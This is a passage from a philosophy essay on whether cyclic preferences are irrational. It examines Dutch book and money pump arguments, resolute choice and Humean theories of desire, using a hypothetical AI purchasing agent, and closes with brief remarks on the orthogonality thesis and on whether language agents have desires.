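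That rescues the asymmetry, but it doesn't explain why a loss that may never happen should discredit the agent's credences today. Ramsey made a different complaint before he mentioned any bookmaker. He wrote that if someone's credences broke the laws of probability, that person's choices would depend on exactly how the options were presented, which Ramsey called absurd.

### One thing at two prices

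The American philosopher Brian Skyrms thought the absurdity was the real fault and the bookmaker was a way of illustrating it. Armendt (1993) develops this reading in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* and calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency". An agent has it if it gives the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, and each evaluation guides its choices.

The agent with the two tickets seems to fit the description. A ticket on S and a ticket on not-S are together equivalent to a dollar. The agent values a dollar at $1 but values the pair of tickets at $1.02. The bookmaker sells it the pair for $1.02, pays out $1 and keeps the two cents.

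On this reading, it doesn't matter if there are no bookmakers, because the agent has the two prices anyway. It also doesn't matter that the agent could make a sure gain by selling the tickets, since the gain comes from the same two prices. Armendt doesn't derive the fault from the advice to pursue one's goals effectively. He thinks it is hard to find a more basic principle from which to argue against evaluating the same thing in two ways. He also allows that the inconsistency may be small and that somebody might even pay the agent well for having it. It is a flaw in the agent's evaluations, but it need not make the agent foolish overall.

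The money pump fits this reading less well. The purchasing agent will pay to exchange A for C and to exchange B for A, but these are different exchanges, so it hasn't put two prices on either of them. To find one thing that it evaluates twice, we have to treat the three swaps as a package. The agent would refuse the package if it were described as "pay $3 and keep A", but seems to accept it when it is described as three swaps. Yet the agent accepted each swap separately, and nobody asked it about all three together. We can't say that it accepts the package unless approving of each part commits it to approving of the whole.

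### Whether separate prices add up

The Dutch book relies on a similar step. Write V for the value that the agent gives a ticket or a set of tickets. To convict it of having a divided mind, we need two equations:

V(ticket on S) + V(ticket on not-S) = V(both tickets) = $1

The right-hand equation is hard to deny, because both tickets together pay exactly $1. Hájek calls the left-hand one the package principle, meaning that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth. The philosopher Frederic Schick rejected this principle in 1986. If he was right, the agent can value each ticket at 51 cents and the pair at $1, and refuse to pay $1.02 for the pair. It then breaks the rules of probability without putting two different prices on the same thing.

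In ordinary life, the value of two bets together often differs from the sum of their separate values. Armendt describes someone who has $2 and needs to get home. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab, which costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die comes up 6, or make the same bet on a 5. But he reasonably refuses to take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk. Bets can also interfere with each other in a different way. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood look worse.

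Armendt answers that the payoffs should include the value the traveller places on the cab ride and the walk home, not just the dollars. If the traveller still refuses the pair after this correction, because he gives extra weight to losing twice, then he should also give extra weight to losing a single bet at double the stake. His odds would then change with the size of the bet. But how strongly he believes in a storm tomorrow shouldn't depend on whether he stands to lose a sailboat or merely needs an umbrella. On Armendt's view, then, the traveller is rejecting the Dutch book argument's starting assumption that credences guide choices at steady odds, rather than exposing a gap in the argument.

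This reply works only against people who value a pair of bets at less than the sum of its parts. Armendt admits that it doesn't work against someone who values the pair at more, such as a customer who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that cover the same risks. Expected utility theory implies that values add up, but anyone who doubts the package principle can also doubt the axioms that imply it. Armendt quotes the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's remark that one of his own axioms "is there because we need it".

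For two tickets that cost 51 cents each, I would expect an explanation of how holding one changes the value of the other. None seems available at such small stakes, so a divided mind remains the natural diagnosis. Each of the three swaps, by contrast, uses up what the one before it delivered, so its value depends on which swaps follow. An agent can approve of each swap as a final transaction and disapprove of the series without putting two prices on the same thing.

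### Two names for one supplier

Suppose supplier A also trades as Norfield Packaging, but the purchasing agent doesn't know this and values a pallet from A at $104 and a pallet from Norfield at $101. A broker who knows they are the same firm can buy a Norfield pallet from the agent for $101 and sell it back as one of A's for $104. The agent has put two prices on the same thing and is certain to lose $3. But it hasn't reasoned badly, because it couldn't have worked out by thinking alone that the two names belong to one firm. It would have had to look the firm up. Hájek makes the same point with Hesperus and Phosphorus, the ancient names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. Someone who had never learned this could sensibly bet that they were different, even though the bet could not win.

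In other cases, the agent could discover the mismatch by thinking alone. For example, it might price a contract differently from a reworded version that is logically equivalent but forty pages long. Dutch book arguments set a standard for an ideal reasoner that sees every logical equivalence, and the agent falls short of it. Hájek asks whether this is really inconsistency or only a failure to notice something. If the agent has never connected the two documents, it seems to have overlooked their equivalence rather than affirmed and denied the same thing.

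The remaining case is an agent that knows Norfield is A but quotes both $104 and $101 anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain the two prices. Hájek still wonders whether giving two evaluations is inconsistency in the logician's sense or mere inconstancy, as when a restaurant's chef is inconsistent. As with the cycle, the answer depends on whether the evaluations are judgments or only dispositions. If the agent judges that the pallet is worth exactly $104 to the manufacturer and also that it is worth exactly $101, the two judgments can't both be true. Dispositions to trade at those prices don't contradict each other, but the agent can't act on both when someone who uses both names asks for a single quote.

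So a divided mind is a contradiction only if the evaluations are judgments and the agent accepts that they concern the same thing. The original preference cycle doesn't meet the second condition, because the purchasing agent knows that A, B and C are three different suppliers.

### Beliefs without bets

Even the agent with the two tickets may have a more basic fault than how it prices them. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, denies that a defect in belief is fundamentally a defect in preference. Imagine a creature with beliefs but no preferences, which is more confident that the truck is late than that the truck is late or damaged. Something is wrong with its beliefs, although it would never value a ticket. A forecasting program that printed probabilities of 0.51 for S and 0.51 for not-S, but never traded, would have a similar defect.

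Ramsey and de Finetti could reply that credences are betting preferences, since they defined credences that way. Christensen finds this reply hard to reconcile with the purpose of Dutch book arguments. High confidence in a statement normally goes with a willingness to bet on it, but it also normally goes with high confidence in whatever the statement implies. Dutch book arguments are about agents whose beliefs don't fit together in this second way. If an agent's beliefs can fail to fit each other, it is hard to see why they can't also fail to fit its bets.

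Christensen's own version of the argument doesn't rely on betting behaviour. He says that a credence of two-thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of two to one. Other things being equal, the agent ought to regard the bet as fair, whether or not it would take it. If an agent's beliefs sanction odds that would guarantee a loss, and pure reasoning can reveal this, then something is wrong with the beliefs. Christensen doesn't offer this as a conclusive proof. Susan Vineberg has objected that "sanctions as fair" is vague, and that the ways of making it precise bring preferences back in. Christensen's complaint doesn't apply to money pumps, which were always about preferences.

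Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, doubts that we can condemn an attitude by pointing to the choices it leads to. His example is Joachim, who is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she is an astrophysicist. Joachim will therefore pay £50 for a ticket worth £100 if Sarah is both, and sell for £40 a ticket worth £100 if she is an astrophysicist. He loses at least £10 whatever the truth about Sarah.

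Pettigrew asks how Joachim's credences lead to his bets. The credences don't guarantee that he will bet, for the reason Christensen gave, and no law of nature guarantees it either. They may make the bets likely, but then the fault could lie in how Joachim acts on his credences. If someone responded to falling in love by eating nothing but mud and leaves for a week, we would criticize the diet, not the love. The credences might instead rationally require Joachim to make the bets, or at least permit him to. Pettigrew thinks this proposal defeats itself. If the credences are irrational, Joachim is rationally required to correct them before he does anything else, and the corrected credences won't permit both bets.

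He also considers the weaker idea that each credence gives Joachim some reason to bet, which other reasons can outweigh. But perfectly good beliefs can also give you reasons for trades that together lose money. Believing that a car is two years old gives you a reason to buy it for £5,000, and believing that it has done 200,000 miles gives you a reason to sell it for £500. You would lose £4,500 by acting on each belief in isolation, but there is nothing wrong with holding both.

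A defender can avoid the charge of self-defeat by making the premise conditional. If Joachim's credences were rational, they would permit him to take both bets. No rational credences permit a sure loss, so his aren't rational. This argument doesn't depend on what irrational credences permit, but it still relies on the package principle to get from permission for each bet to permission for both.

Pettigrew applies his objection to money pumps too, because preferring something goes with hoping for it and intending to choose it, as well as paying for it. The objection works for people, but the purchasing agent may have no gap between preferring and paying. If its preferences are just the rule by which it makes swaps, having them guarantees the swaps by definition, so nobody can excuse the preferences by blaming how the agent acts on them.

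### Seeing the pump coming

Schick also objected that an agent can notice the pump and stop. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related objection that the agent in the standard story treats every choice as its last.

Suppose the purchasing agent knows in advance that the broker will make the three offers in the table, and that a refusal will end the dealings. It can reason backwards from the last offer. If it holds B, it will exchange B for A. Exchanging C for B would therefore leave it with A, and since it prefers C to A, it will keep C. Knowing this, it pays $1 to exchange A for C, then refuses the next offer. Its preferences are still cyclic, but it ends up with a contract it prefers to the one it started with.

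This escape depends on the broker giving up. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz argues that a persistent exploiter can pump even an agent that looks ahead. Suppose the broker will visit three times, whatever the agent does, and each time will offer a supplier the agent prefers to its current one. On the last visit, the agent will accept. If it holds C on the second visit, accepting B leads to A at the end, while refusing leads to B. It prefers A to B, so it accepts. If it still holds A on the second visit, accepting C leads to B and refusing leads to C, so it accepts again. On the first visit, accepting C therefore leads through B back to A, while refusing leads to B. The agent prefers A to B even after the extra fee, so it accepts and pays $3 to end up where it began, despite having foreseen every step.

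Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice offers a more reliable defence. A resolute agent adopts a plan and sticks to it, even when it would later prefer to do something else. The purchasing agent could resolve to switch to C and stay there. When the broker offers B again, the agent would have to refuse, although it prefers B to C. Piper thinks Schick's solution depends on McClennen's, because noticing a pattern in your past choices won't help unless you can resolve to break it and keep that resolve.

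Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute. He suggests that whether an action is rational doesn't depend on the whole course of action to which it belongs. *Money-Pump Arguments* also holds that resolute choice runs into trouble once someone spells it out in detail. But it may be easy to make software resolute. A developer could prevent the purchasing agent's repeated losses, without changing its preferences, by limiting it to one change of supplier a year. Anyone who thinks the agent would still be irrational must think that something other than the losses is wrong with the cycle.

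### All three suppliers at once

Johan Gustafsson tried to isolate that other fault in a 2013 article. He replaced the series of trades with a single choice among suppliers A, B and C. Whichever supplier the agent picks, it prefers another, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's own preferences in this way. With no fees or later offers, the agent can't avoid this by looking ahead or sticking to a plan. Levy (2014) replies in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that critics can construct parallel objections to this version too.

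Piper objects that cyclical preferences can arise only over time, not in a single choice. If Mr S chooses once among three posts, she argues, the post he takes is the one he most prefers, because only his choice determines what he prefers. He might rank the three in order or treat some of them as ties, but to have cyclical preferences he must already have compared the posts in pairs, and so have chosen more than once.

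One premise of this argument is that preferences are revealed only in actual choices. Piper attributes the premise to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, rejects it herself in a footnote, and says that Gustafsson would need another account of preference to replace it. But treating preferences as dispositions seems to be enough. A glass can be disposed to ring if you tap it and, at the same time, disposed to shatter if you drop it. Similarly, the purchasing agent has its rule before it compares any suppliers, and that rule determines all three picks. The manufacturer could even get all three picks at the same time by running three copies of the agent, each with a different pair of suppliers.

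A better objection to the single-choice argument is that the agent's rule covers only pairs. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks why an agent with cyclical preferences should accept the principle Gustafsson uses, "Never take an option if you prefer another." This is good advice for an agent with complete and transitive preferences, because following it lets the agent do as well as it can by its own ranking. An agent with cyclical preferences can't follow it when all three suppliers are on offer. That may show that the agent needs different advice, not that its preferences are irrational.

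Thoma's candidate is a rule that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972. The agent looks for a group of options where it prefers nothing outside the group to anything inside, and which contains no smaller group that meets the same condition. It may then pick any member. Suppose we add a supplier F that is more expensive and less punctual than A, B and C. Schwartz's rule permits any of those three and forbids F. The agent's preferences still guide its choice, even though it can't satisfy all of them.

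### Why the fee matters

If Gustafsson is right, the fee is irrelevant, since the agent would choose against its preferences even if the broker charged nothing. Thoma disagrees. Most people wouldn't think an agent foolish if it exchanged A for C for free and then stopped, but they would if it paid $3 for a contract it already had.

The agent's preferences among complete outcomes can't explain this. Let A− be the contract with A after the agent has paid the $3. The agent prefers both A and C to A−, but it prefers A− to B. So A− beats one of the other outcomes and loses to two. The same is true of B, which beats C and loses to A and A−. If the agent's preferences allow it to end up with B, they give it no reason to avoid A−. Schwartz's rule permits both outcomes, so it lets the agent pay $3 for nothing.

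Thoma concludes that we should judge choices by simpler desires, such as the desire for money, instead of by rankings of complete outcomes. The agent with A− has less money than it could have had and has gained nothing else that it wants. That is why the pump looks like a failure of instrumental rationality, which consists in taking good means to one's ends.

Even then, a needless loss may not always be irrational. Thoma discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son. Abraham can't weigh obedience against his son's life, so either choice seems permissible. He sets off up the mountain, changes his mind halfway and comes home. His son no longer trusts him. Abraham could have avoided this by staying at home, but each decision was permissible when he made it. Thoma notes a possible reply, that an action is sometimes irrational only because of the series it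 belongs to.

She also finds that wanting to avoid waste doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to remove a cycle. The agent can avoid waste by refusing a swap at the right moment or by temporarily changing a preference, but then it won't always choose the same way between the same two options. For example, the agent that looked ahead kept C when the broker offered B, although it would have taken B if there had been no further offers. Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality requires acyclic preferences only of agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. The purchasing agent may not want this, though the manufacturer probably does want it to treat the same two suppliers alike on every occasion. That gives the manufacturer a reason to remove the cycle, but it doesn't show that the agent has reasoned badly.

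## Humean accounts of motivation and conflicting desires

On Thoma's view, an agent has no instrumental reason to remove a preference cycle if it doesn't want its choices to be stable. A Humean goes further and denies that anyone's wants can be rationally criticized. This view is named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who defended it in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. By reasoning, the purchasing agent can correct its beliefs about suppliers and find better means to its ends, but its wants can't be mistaken. They also can't contradict each other, because only things that are true or false can.

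### Two theories with one name

Philosophers use the label "Humean" for distinct views of practical reason, as Mason points out, and also for a theory of what makes people act. Sinhababu (2011) states the two main theories separately in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. The Humean theory of motivation, which is about what causes action, holds that an agent acts only if it has a desire and a belief that the action will bring about what it desires. The Humean theory of practical reason, which is about what justifies action, holds that an agent has a reason to do something to the extent that doing it promotes the satisfaction of its desires.

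The Humean theory of motivation doesn't entail the Humean theory of practical reason. Suppose a human buyer takes bribes from the worst supplier in town. If the theory of motivation is true, some desire moved him, perhaps a desire for money. A critic of the theory of practical reason can agree and still say that the buyer had a reason to refuse, even though he had no desire to. The critic should then expect the buyer to ignore that reason, but people often ignore reasons.

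To get from one theory to the other, Humeans often use what the philosopher Mark Schroeder calls the Classical Argument:

1. Having a reason to do something requires being motivated to do it.
2. Being motivated to do it requires a desire.
3. So having a reason to do it requires a desire.

The theory of motivation supplies only line 2. Line 1 is a claim about reasons, and the buyer's critic rejects it.

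Even line 3 doesn't settle whether a preference cycle is a fault. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, divides the Humean theory of practical reason into two claims. One is that whoever has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means to it. The other is that reasons ultimately come from an agent's desires, in a broad sense that includes caring about something or valuing it. The purchasing agent's picks fit both claims, since it has a desire behind each pick and each pick is a means to satisfying that desire. Anyone who wants to condemn the cycle, or to defend it, needs a further argument about how desires fit together. (Moderate Humeans, who think that some combinations of preferences are irrational though no single preference is, owe such an argument too.)

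### Why a desire cannot be false

Hume's own argument is a defence of the cycle. In steps, it runs:

1. Contradiction holds only between things that can be true or false.
2. Only something that represents the world as being a certain way can be true or false.
3. A desire does not represent the world as being a certain way.
4. So a desire can't be true or false.
5. So desires can't contradict one another.

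Line 3 comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*. Hume calls a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, an "original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything else. He writes that his anger no more refers to another object than his being thirsty or "more than five foot high" does. Later in the *Treatise*, he defines reason as "the discovery of truth or falshood" and denies that passions and actions can agree or disagree with the facts. He adds that they imply no reference to other passions and actions. This extends the argument from single desires to combinations of them, because one preference could contradict another only if it denied something the other affirmed.

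The comparison with height goes too far, because a desire for packing cases is about packing cases, whereas being five feet tall isn't about anything. But line 3 doesn't need the comparison. If a stock record lists forty pallets and the warehouse holds thirty, the record is wrong. An order for forty pallets is also about pallets, but it isn't wrong just because the warehouse holds thirty. Desires are like the order in this respect, so even a desire for Friday's truck to be both late and punctual would be impossible to satisfy rather than false.

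Hume allows that a desire can be called unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. In both cases, he thinks the real error is in a belief. His example is longing for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, a longing that stops once someone convinces him that it isn't. If the purchasing agent preferred A to B only because it had misread A's delivery record, the correct figure would end the preference. But the agent's cycle of preferences is based on accurate prices and delivery records, so no correction that Hume thinks reason can make would end it.

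Hume defends much stranger preferences than the agent's. He writes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of ...", or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. He thinks a trivial good can produce a stronger desire than a great one, and he finds this no more surprising than a well-placed one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds.

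### Inconsistency without falsehood

The fact that reports about desires are true or false doesn't make the desires themselves true or false. Suppose a manufacturer wants a truck to come on Friday because he needs the cases, and also wants it not to come on Friday because he has hired a crew to resurface the yard. Both reports are true, because "he wants the truck not to come" doesn't contradict "he wants the truck to come." The claim that would contradict it is "he does not want the truck to come."

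Intentions are a better test of Hume's argument. Suppose a driver intends to be in Leeds at noon and also intends to be in Bristol at noon. If his truck breaks down, he will fail to do what he intended, but that won't make his intentions false. Yet the two intentions are inconsistent, and he ought to drop one. Some philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, in which case the driver's fault would lie in his beliefs. But someone can intend to stop at the depot while doubting that he will remember, so the belief doesn't seem essential. If that is right, attitudes can be inconsistent without being true or false. Hume's argument then shows that desires can't contradict each other in the strict sense, but preferences might still be inconsistent in the way the driver's intentions are.

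Schroeder's work on moral language helps identify what kind of inconsistency this would be. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describing facts. Schroeder (2008) argues in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* that expressivists had failed to explain why "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" are inconsistent. In his book *Being For*, he calls an attitude "inconsistency-transmitting" if two instances of it are inconsistent exactly when their contents are. Belief is the standard example. Believing that the truck is late is inconsistent with believing that it isn't, because the contents of the two beliefs are inconsistent. Schroeder calls this A-type inconsistency, and the driver's intentions seem to fit it too.

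In other cases, people seem to have opposed attitudes to the same thing, such as disapproving of stealing and tolerating it. The contents can't explain the clash, because both attitudes are about stealing. Schroeder thinks every reasonable form of inconsistency between attitudes is A-type, but Derek Baker and Jack Woods disagree in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency* (2015). They give examples of what they call B-type inconsistency, where different attitudes seem inconsistent even though their contents are consistent.

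Desire isn't inconsistency-transmitting. The manufacturer wants the truck to come and also wants it not to come. The contents of these desires are inconsistent, but he has a difficult decision to make, not a fault to correct. Preference is harder to classify. The purchasing agent has the same attitude to three contents, so any inconsistency ought to be A-type. But "A rather than B", "B rather than C" and "C rather than A" are inconsistent contents only if "rather than" is transitive, which is the point in dispute. The inconsistency isn't clearly B-type either, since Piper's Gertrude seems to have opposed attitudes to chocolate only if we leave out which flavour she is comparing it with.

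The English philosopher Bernard Williams compared conflicts of desire with conflicts of belief in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. If you discover that two of your beliefs conflict, you learn that at least one is false, and you can't keep believing something you have decided is false. But a desire that loses out to another can persist, perhaps as regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he later argued that rationality requires us to see conflicts of belief, but not ethical conflicts, as ultimately eliminable. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* connects this with his distrust of ethical theories, which are meant to eliminate conflict even though motivations can properly conflict.

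This contrast helps the purchasing agent less than it might seem to. A manufacturer who wants cheap cases and punctual deliveries will go on wanting both even if he learns that no supplier is best at both, and expected utility theorists don't object to that. But a preference for A over B results from weighing price against punctuality for that pair, so it settles a conflict between desires, much as an intention does. When Savage looked at the three preferences in his own cycle together, one of them disappeared, which suggests that preferences can also respond to conflict as beliefs do. His reaction isn't universal, since people who make the Allais choices often keep their preferences after someone points out the conflict with independence.

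### Whether the agent can satisfy all three preferences

The driver's intentions are inconsistent because he can't carry out both. We can test the cycle the same way by asking whether the agent could satisfy all three of its preferences.

Suppose that satisfying the preference for A over B means choosing A when only A and B are available, and likewise for the other pairs. On Monday only A and B have stock, and the agent orders from A. On Tuesday only B and C have stock, and it orders from B. On Wednesday only A and C have stock, and it orders from C. The agent has then satisfied all three preferences, and it could do the same every week.

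On Thursday all three suppliers have stock. If the agent's preferences rule out choosing a supplier when it prefers another available one, it will violate one of those preferences whatever it does.

| The agent orders from | It breaches its preference for |
|---|---|
| A | C over A |
| B | A over B |
| C | B over C |

The three preferences therefore conflict only when the agent faces certain sets of options. Similarly, a clerk who promises to meet every truck and attend every board meeting can keep both promises for years, as long as no truck arrives during a meeting.

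An agent whose preferences contain no cycles never has this problem when the menu is finite. If it starts from any option and keeps moving to one it prefers, it can never return to an option it has left, because that would complete a cycle. It must therefore eventually run out of moves. It prefers nothing on the menu to the last option it reaches, so it can take that option without breaching any preference.

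This proof doesn't need transitivity. The buyer with a preferential gap between A and C violates transitivity without having a cycle, and can still take A on Thursday. So the test of joint satisfiability supports at most a ban on cycles, which is weaker than the transitivity axiom.

It supports even that ban only if preferences between pairs ought to govern choices among three options, which Thoma denied in her reply to Gustafsson's single-choice argument. A Humean can add that people often have desires they can't all satisfy, and nobody calls them irrational for it. This reply is good if preferences are like desires. If they are more like intentions, then on Thursday the agent is in the same position as the driver. The cases still differ, because the driver's plans can't succeed under any circumstances, while the agent's preferences cause no trouble from Monday to Wednesday.

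### Room for irrational action

If no desire is contrary to reason, a Humean may find it hard to say what is. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised this problem in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). The least that reason could require is that people take the means to their ends. But on Korsgaard's reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what they want most, and judges what they want most by what they do, so nobody could fail to pursue their ends.

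Sinhababu makes the charge precise by combining two claims:

- Agents do whatever maximizes expected desire satisfaction.
- It is rational for agents to do whatever maximizes expected desire satisfaction.

Expected desire satisfaction is calculated like expected utility, using the agent's own probabilities and replacing utility with the satisfaction of its desires. Together, the two claims imply that everything anyone does is rational. In *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin compares a theory with this problem to the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands only what is going to happen anyway.

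Korsgaard's example is Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses them because he has a horror of injections. He is not mistaken about the facts, and he agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding injections. He seems irrational, but the two claims imply that he isn't.

Sinhababu replies that the two claims should use different measures of a desire's strength. What an agent does depends on the motivational force of its desires at the moment of action, while what it is rational for the agent to do depends on their standing strength, which stays the same as the agent's attention shifts. Seeing or vividly imagining something can increase a desire's motivational force. Using invented numbers, suppose Howard's desire for a long life has a standing strength of 10 and his aversion to injections a standing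 strength of 3. If the sight of the needle multiplies the force of the aversion by four, its force reaches 12 and he refuses the injections. His refusal is irrational because having them would still satisfy his standing desires better.

Sinhababu supports the distinction with the example of a smoker who is trying to quit. The smoker avoids smoky places because he knows the smoke would intensify his desire for a cigarette. We say he wants to quit more than he wants to smoke, even though he would smoke if he went to such a place. His standing desires explain why he stays away, and the force of the craving explains why he would smoke there.

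Korsgaard anticipated this kind of reply and argued that if Howard ought to do what he "really wants" even when he is tempted not to, then reason requires more of him than taking the means to his ends. Sinhababu doesn't see why a Humean must equate the rational action with the one the agent performs. The Classical Argument would commit Humeans to this if it implied that an action is rational only when the agent is most motivated to do it, so he gives up that argument. He recommends defending the Humean theory of rationality by appealing to its fit with our intuitions about reasons. This answers Korsgaard, but it means that Humeans can't derive their theory of rationality from their theory of motivation.

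The reply is less useful for judging the purchasing agent. If standing strengths work like numbers, they can't form a circle, so a cycle must come from temporary changes in force. The auditor could then consult the agent's standing desires and identify the choice of C over A as a lapse. But the agent applies the same rule every time, and its preference for C over A is as stable as the other two, so the four-dollar saving doesn't seem to affect it as the needle affects Howard. If its standing desires themselves form a circle, no choice among the three suppliers maximizes their satisfaction, and Sinhababu's theory doesn't identify a rational choice. He explains how an agent can fail to act on coherent desires, but not what is wrong with having incoherent ones.

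### Whether Hume had a theory of rational choice

Hume may not have been trying to say which choices are rational. Hubin says that Hume doesn't seem to have any theory of practical rationality, and the economist Robert Sugden reads him as having no theory of rational choice. On this reading, Hume could agree with Korsgaard that he leaves no room for irrational action, because he leaves no room for rational action either. He writes in the *Treatise* that actions may be laudable or blameable, "but they cannot be reasonable".

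In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper (1988) reads Hume differently, as holding that acting rationally is finding and using the most efficient means to whatever one wants. On this view, mathematics helps us to calculate causes and effects more accurately, and knowledge of causes helps us to get pleasant things and avoid painful ones, but reason cannot determine whether those ends are rational. Someone whose only aim is to count blades of grass, or to spend every evening howling at the moon, is therefore rational if they do it efficiently. Piper thinks these implications count against the view. Other scholars have tried to defend Hume by finding limits on rational ends elsewhere in his work, but she argues that he meant what he wrote.

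The passages about error favour Sugden and Hubin. By a standard of efficiency, someone who knows the best means to their end and doesn't use it would be at fault. But this person makes neither of the two errors Hume recognizes, because both involve a false belief.

How we read Hume affects whether he can be cited to defend a preference cycle. If he thought that rational agents satisfy their desires as efficiently as possible, his view requires an option that satisfies them best, and the purchasing agent has no such option when all three suppliers have stock. If he had no theory of rational choice, he would explain each pick only by the desire that caused it. The manufacturer could then cite him to deny that the agent is irrational, but not to claim that it is rational.

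### Action without desire

Piper also criticizes the Humean theory of motivation. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she calls it the belief-desire model and distinguishes it from the utility-maximizing model of rationality, though she thinks the two together make up the Humean conception of the self. Her earlier paper *Two Conceptions of the Self* (Piper, 1985) takes a desire to be a disposition to feel pleasure in thinking about something and disappointment at not getting it. She argues that people often act without such a desire, as when they answer the telephone by saying "Hello?" or cross the road when the light is green, and that habit and upbringing explain these actions better.

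A Humean can reply by using "desire" as broadly as Hubin does, for any favourable attitude that might move someone to act. Piper answers that desire is necessary for action only if we understand it so broadly that the claim becomes trivial. The purchasing agent's rule does look more like crossing at the green light than like craving a cigarette. But even if the rule moves the agent without any desire, that doesn't make its cycle a contradiction, because "Pick the cheaper supplier if the prices differ by more than three dollars" is an instruction, and instructions, like desires, aren't true or false.

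Piper also objects to the Humean account of how people evaluate their own desires. Humeans often appeal to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Suppose the purchasing agent wanted to be the kind of agent that puts punctuality first. It could then give up its preference for C over A. But it might equally have wanted to be thrifty, and it would need a third-order desire to choose between these ideals, a fourth-order desire to assess that one, and so on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt holds that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Piper replies that the commitment is arbitrary if the person has no grounds for it, and that if the grounds are another desire, the series starts again. She concludes that the grounds must come from reason.

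That conclusion depends on there being a non-arbitrary answer. A Humean can accept that nothing beyond the agent's desires makes it correct to give up one preference rather than another. Savage didn't claim that the preference he reversed was the only one he could have reversed.

### Intelligence and goals

Hume's separation of belief from motivation also bears on what advanced AI systems might want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the Humean theory of motivation is true, beliefs alone can't motivate. This would defeat the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths and that believing them would motivate it to act well.

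But Bostrom doesn't rest his orthogonality thesis on the Humean theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a system might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also avoids the question of which goals are rational, since by "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this is irrational, but he thinks the man could still be highly intelligent.

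The Tuesday man has a bizarre preference, but he could rank all his options consistently. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, so it doesn't show whether intelligence would remove a cycle from the agent's preferences. An agent could be excellent at predicting which truck will be late and still have no best supplier to plan for, if its preferences among suppliers form a cycle.

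### Whether language agents have desires

The purchasing agent can have conflicting desires only if it has desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents have them on most theories of desire. A language agent is a language model inside a larger program that stores its observations, goals and plans as text. The program feeds relevant parts of this text back to the model, which uses them to plan what to do next.

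Their main example is a set of characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended a common theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner has that disposition. For Davidson and Daniel Dennett, an agent has the beliefs and desires that make rational sense of its behaviour. The planner also meets this condition, because its many conversations would be hard to explain without the goal of a party.

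Theories that tie desire to feeling are less favourable to the view that language agents have desires. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If language agents can't be conscious, they can't feel pleasure, so on this theory they have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had desires before knowing whether they were conscious. These examples make the hedonic theory less attractive but don't refute it, since its defenders can say that an agent that feels no pleasure has goals and only resembles one with desires.

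The theories also give different accounts of a preference cycle. On Stalnaker's theory, the purchasing agent can have all three preferences, because it can have a separate disposition for each pair. Davidson has to find a pattern of desires that makes the agent's choices rational. He might credit it with wanting low prices and punctual deliveries, but could not credit it with three preferences in a circle, because he holds that "preferred to" is transitive in the way "longer than" is.

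According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a desire in a language agent is a stored sentence that begins "You desire that". Such a sentence can be true or false, but this need not undermine Hume's argument. "You desire that the order goes to A" counts as a desire because of what it leads the agent to do, and it would have the same effect if the program stored it as the instruction "Get the order to A". A memory that also contained "You do not desire that the order goes to A" would contain a contradiction. But the three sentences recording the purchasing agent's cycle don't contradict each other, whether the program stores them as descriptions or as instructions.

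## The view that inconsistent preferences are misdescribed

On Hume's argument, the purchasing agent's three preferences do form a circle, but they cannot be contrary to reason. A defender of the agent could instead deny that they form a circle, because whoever listed the options may have given one name to two different things.

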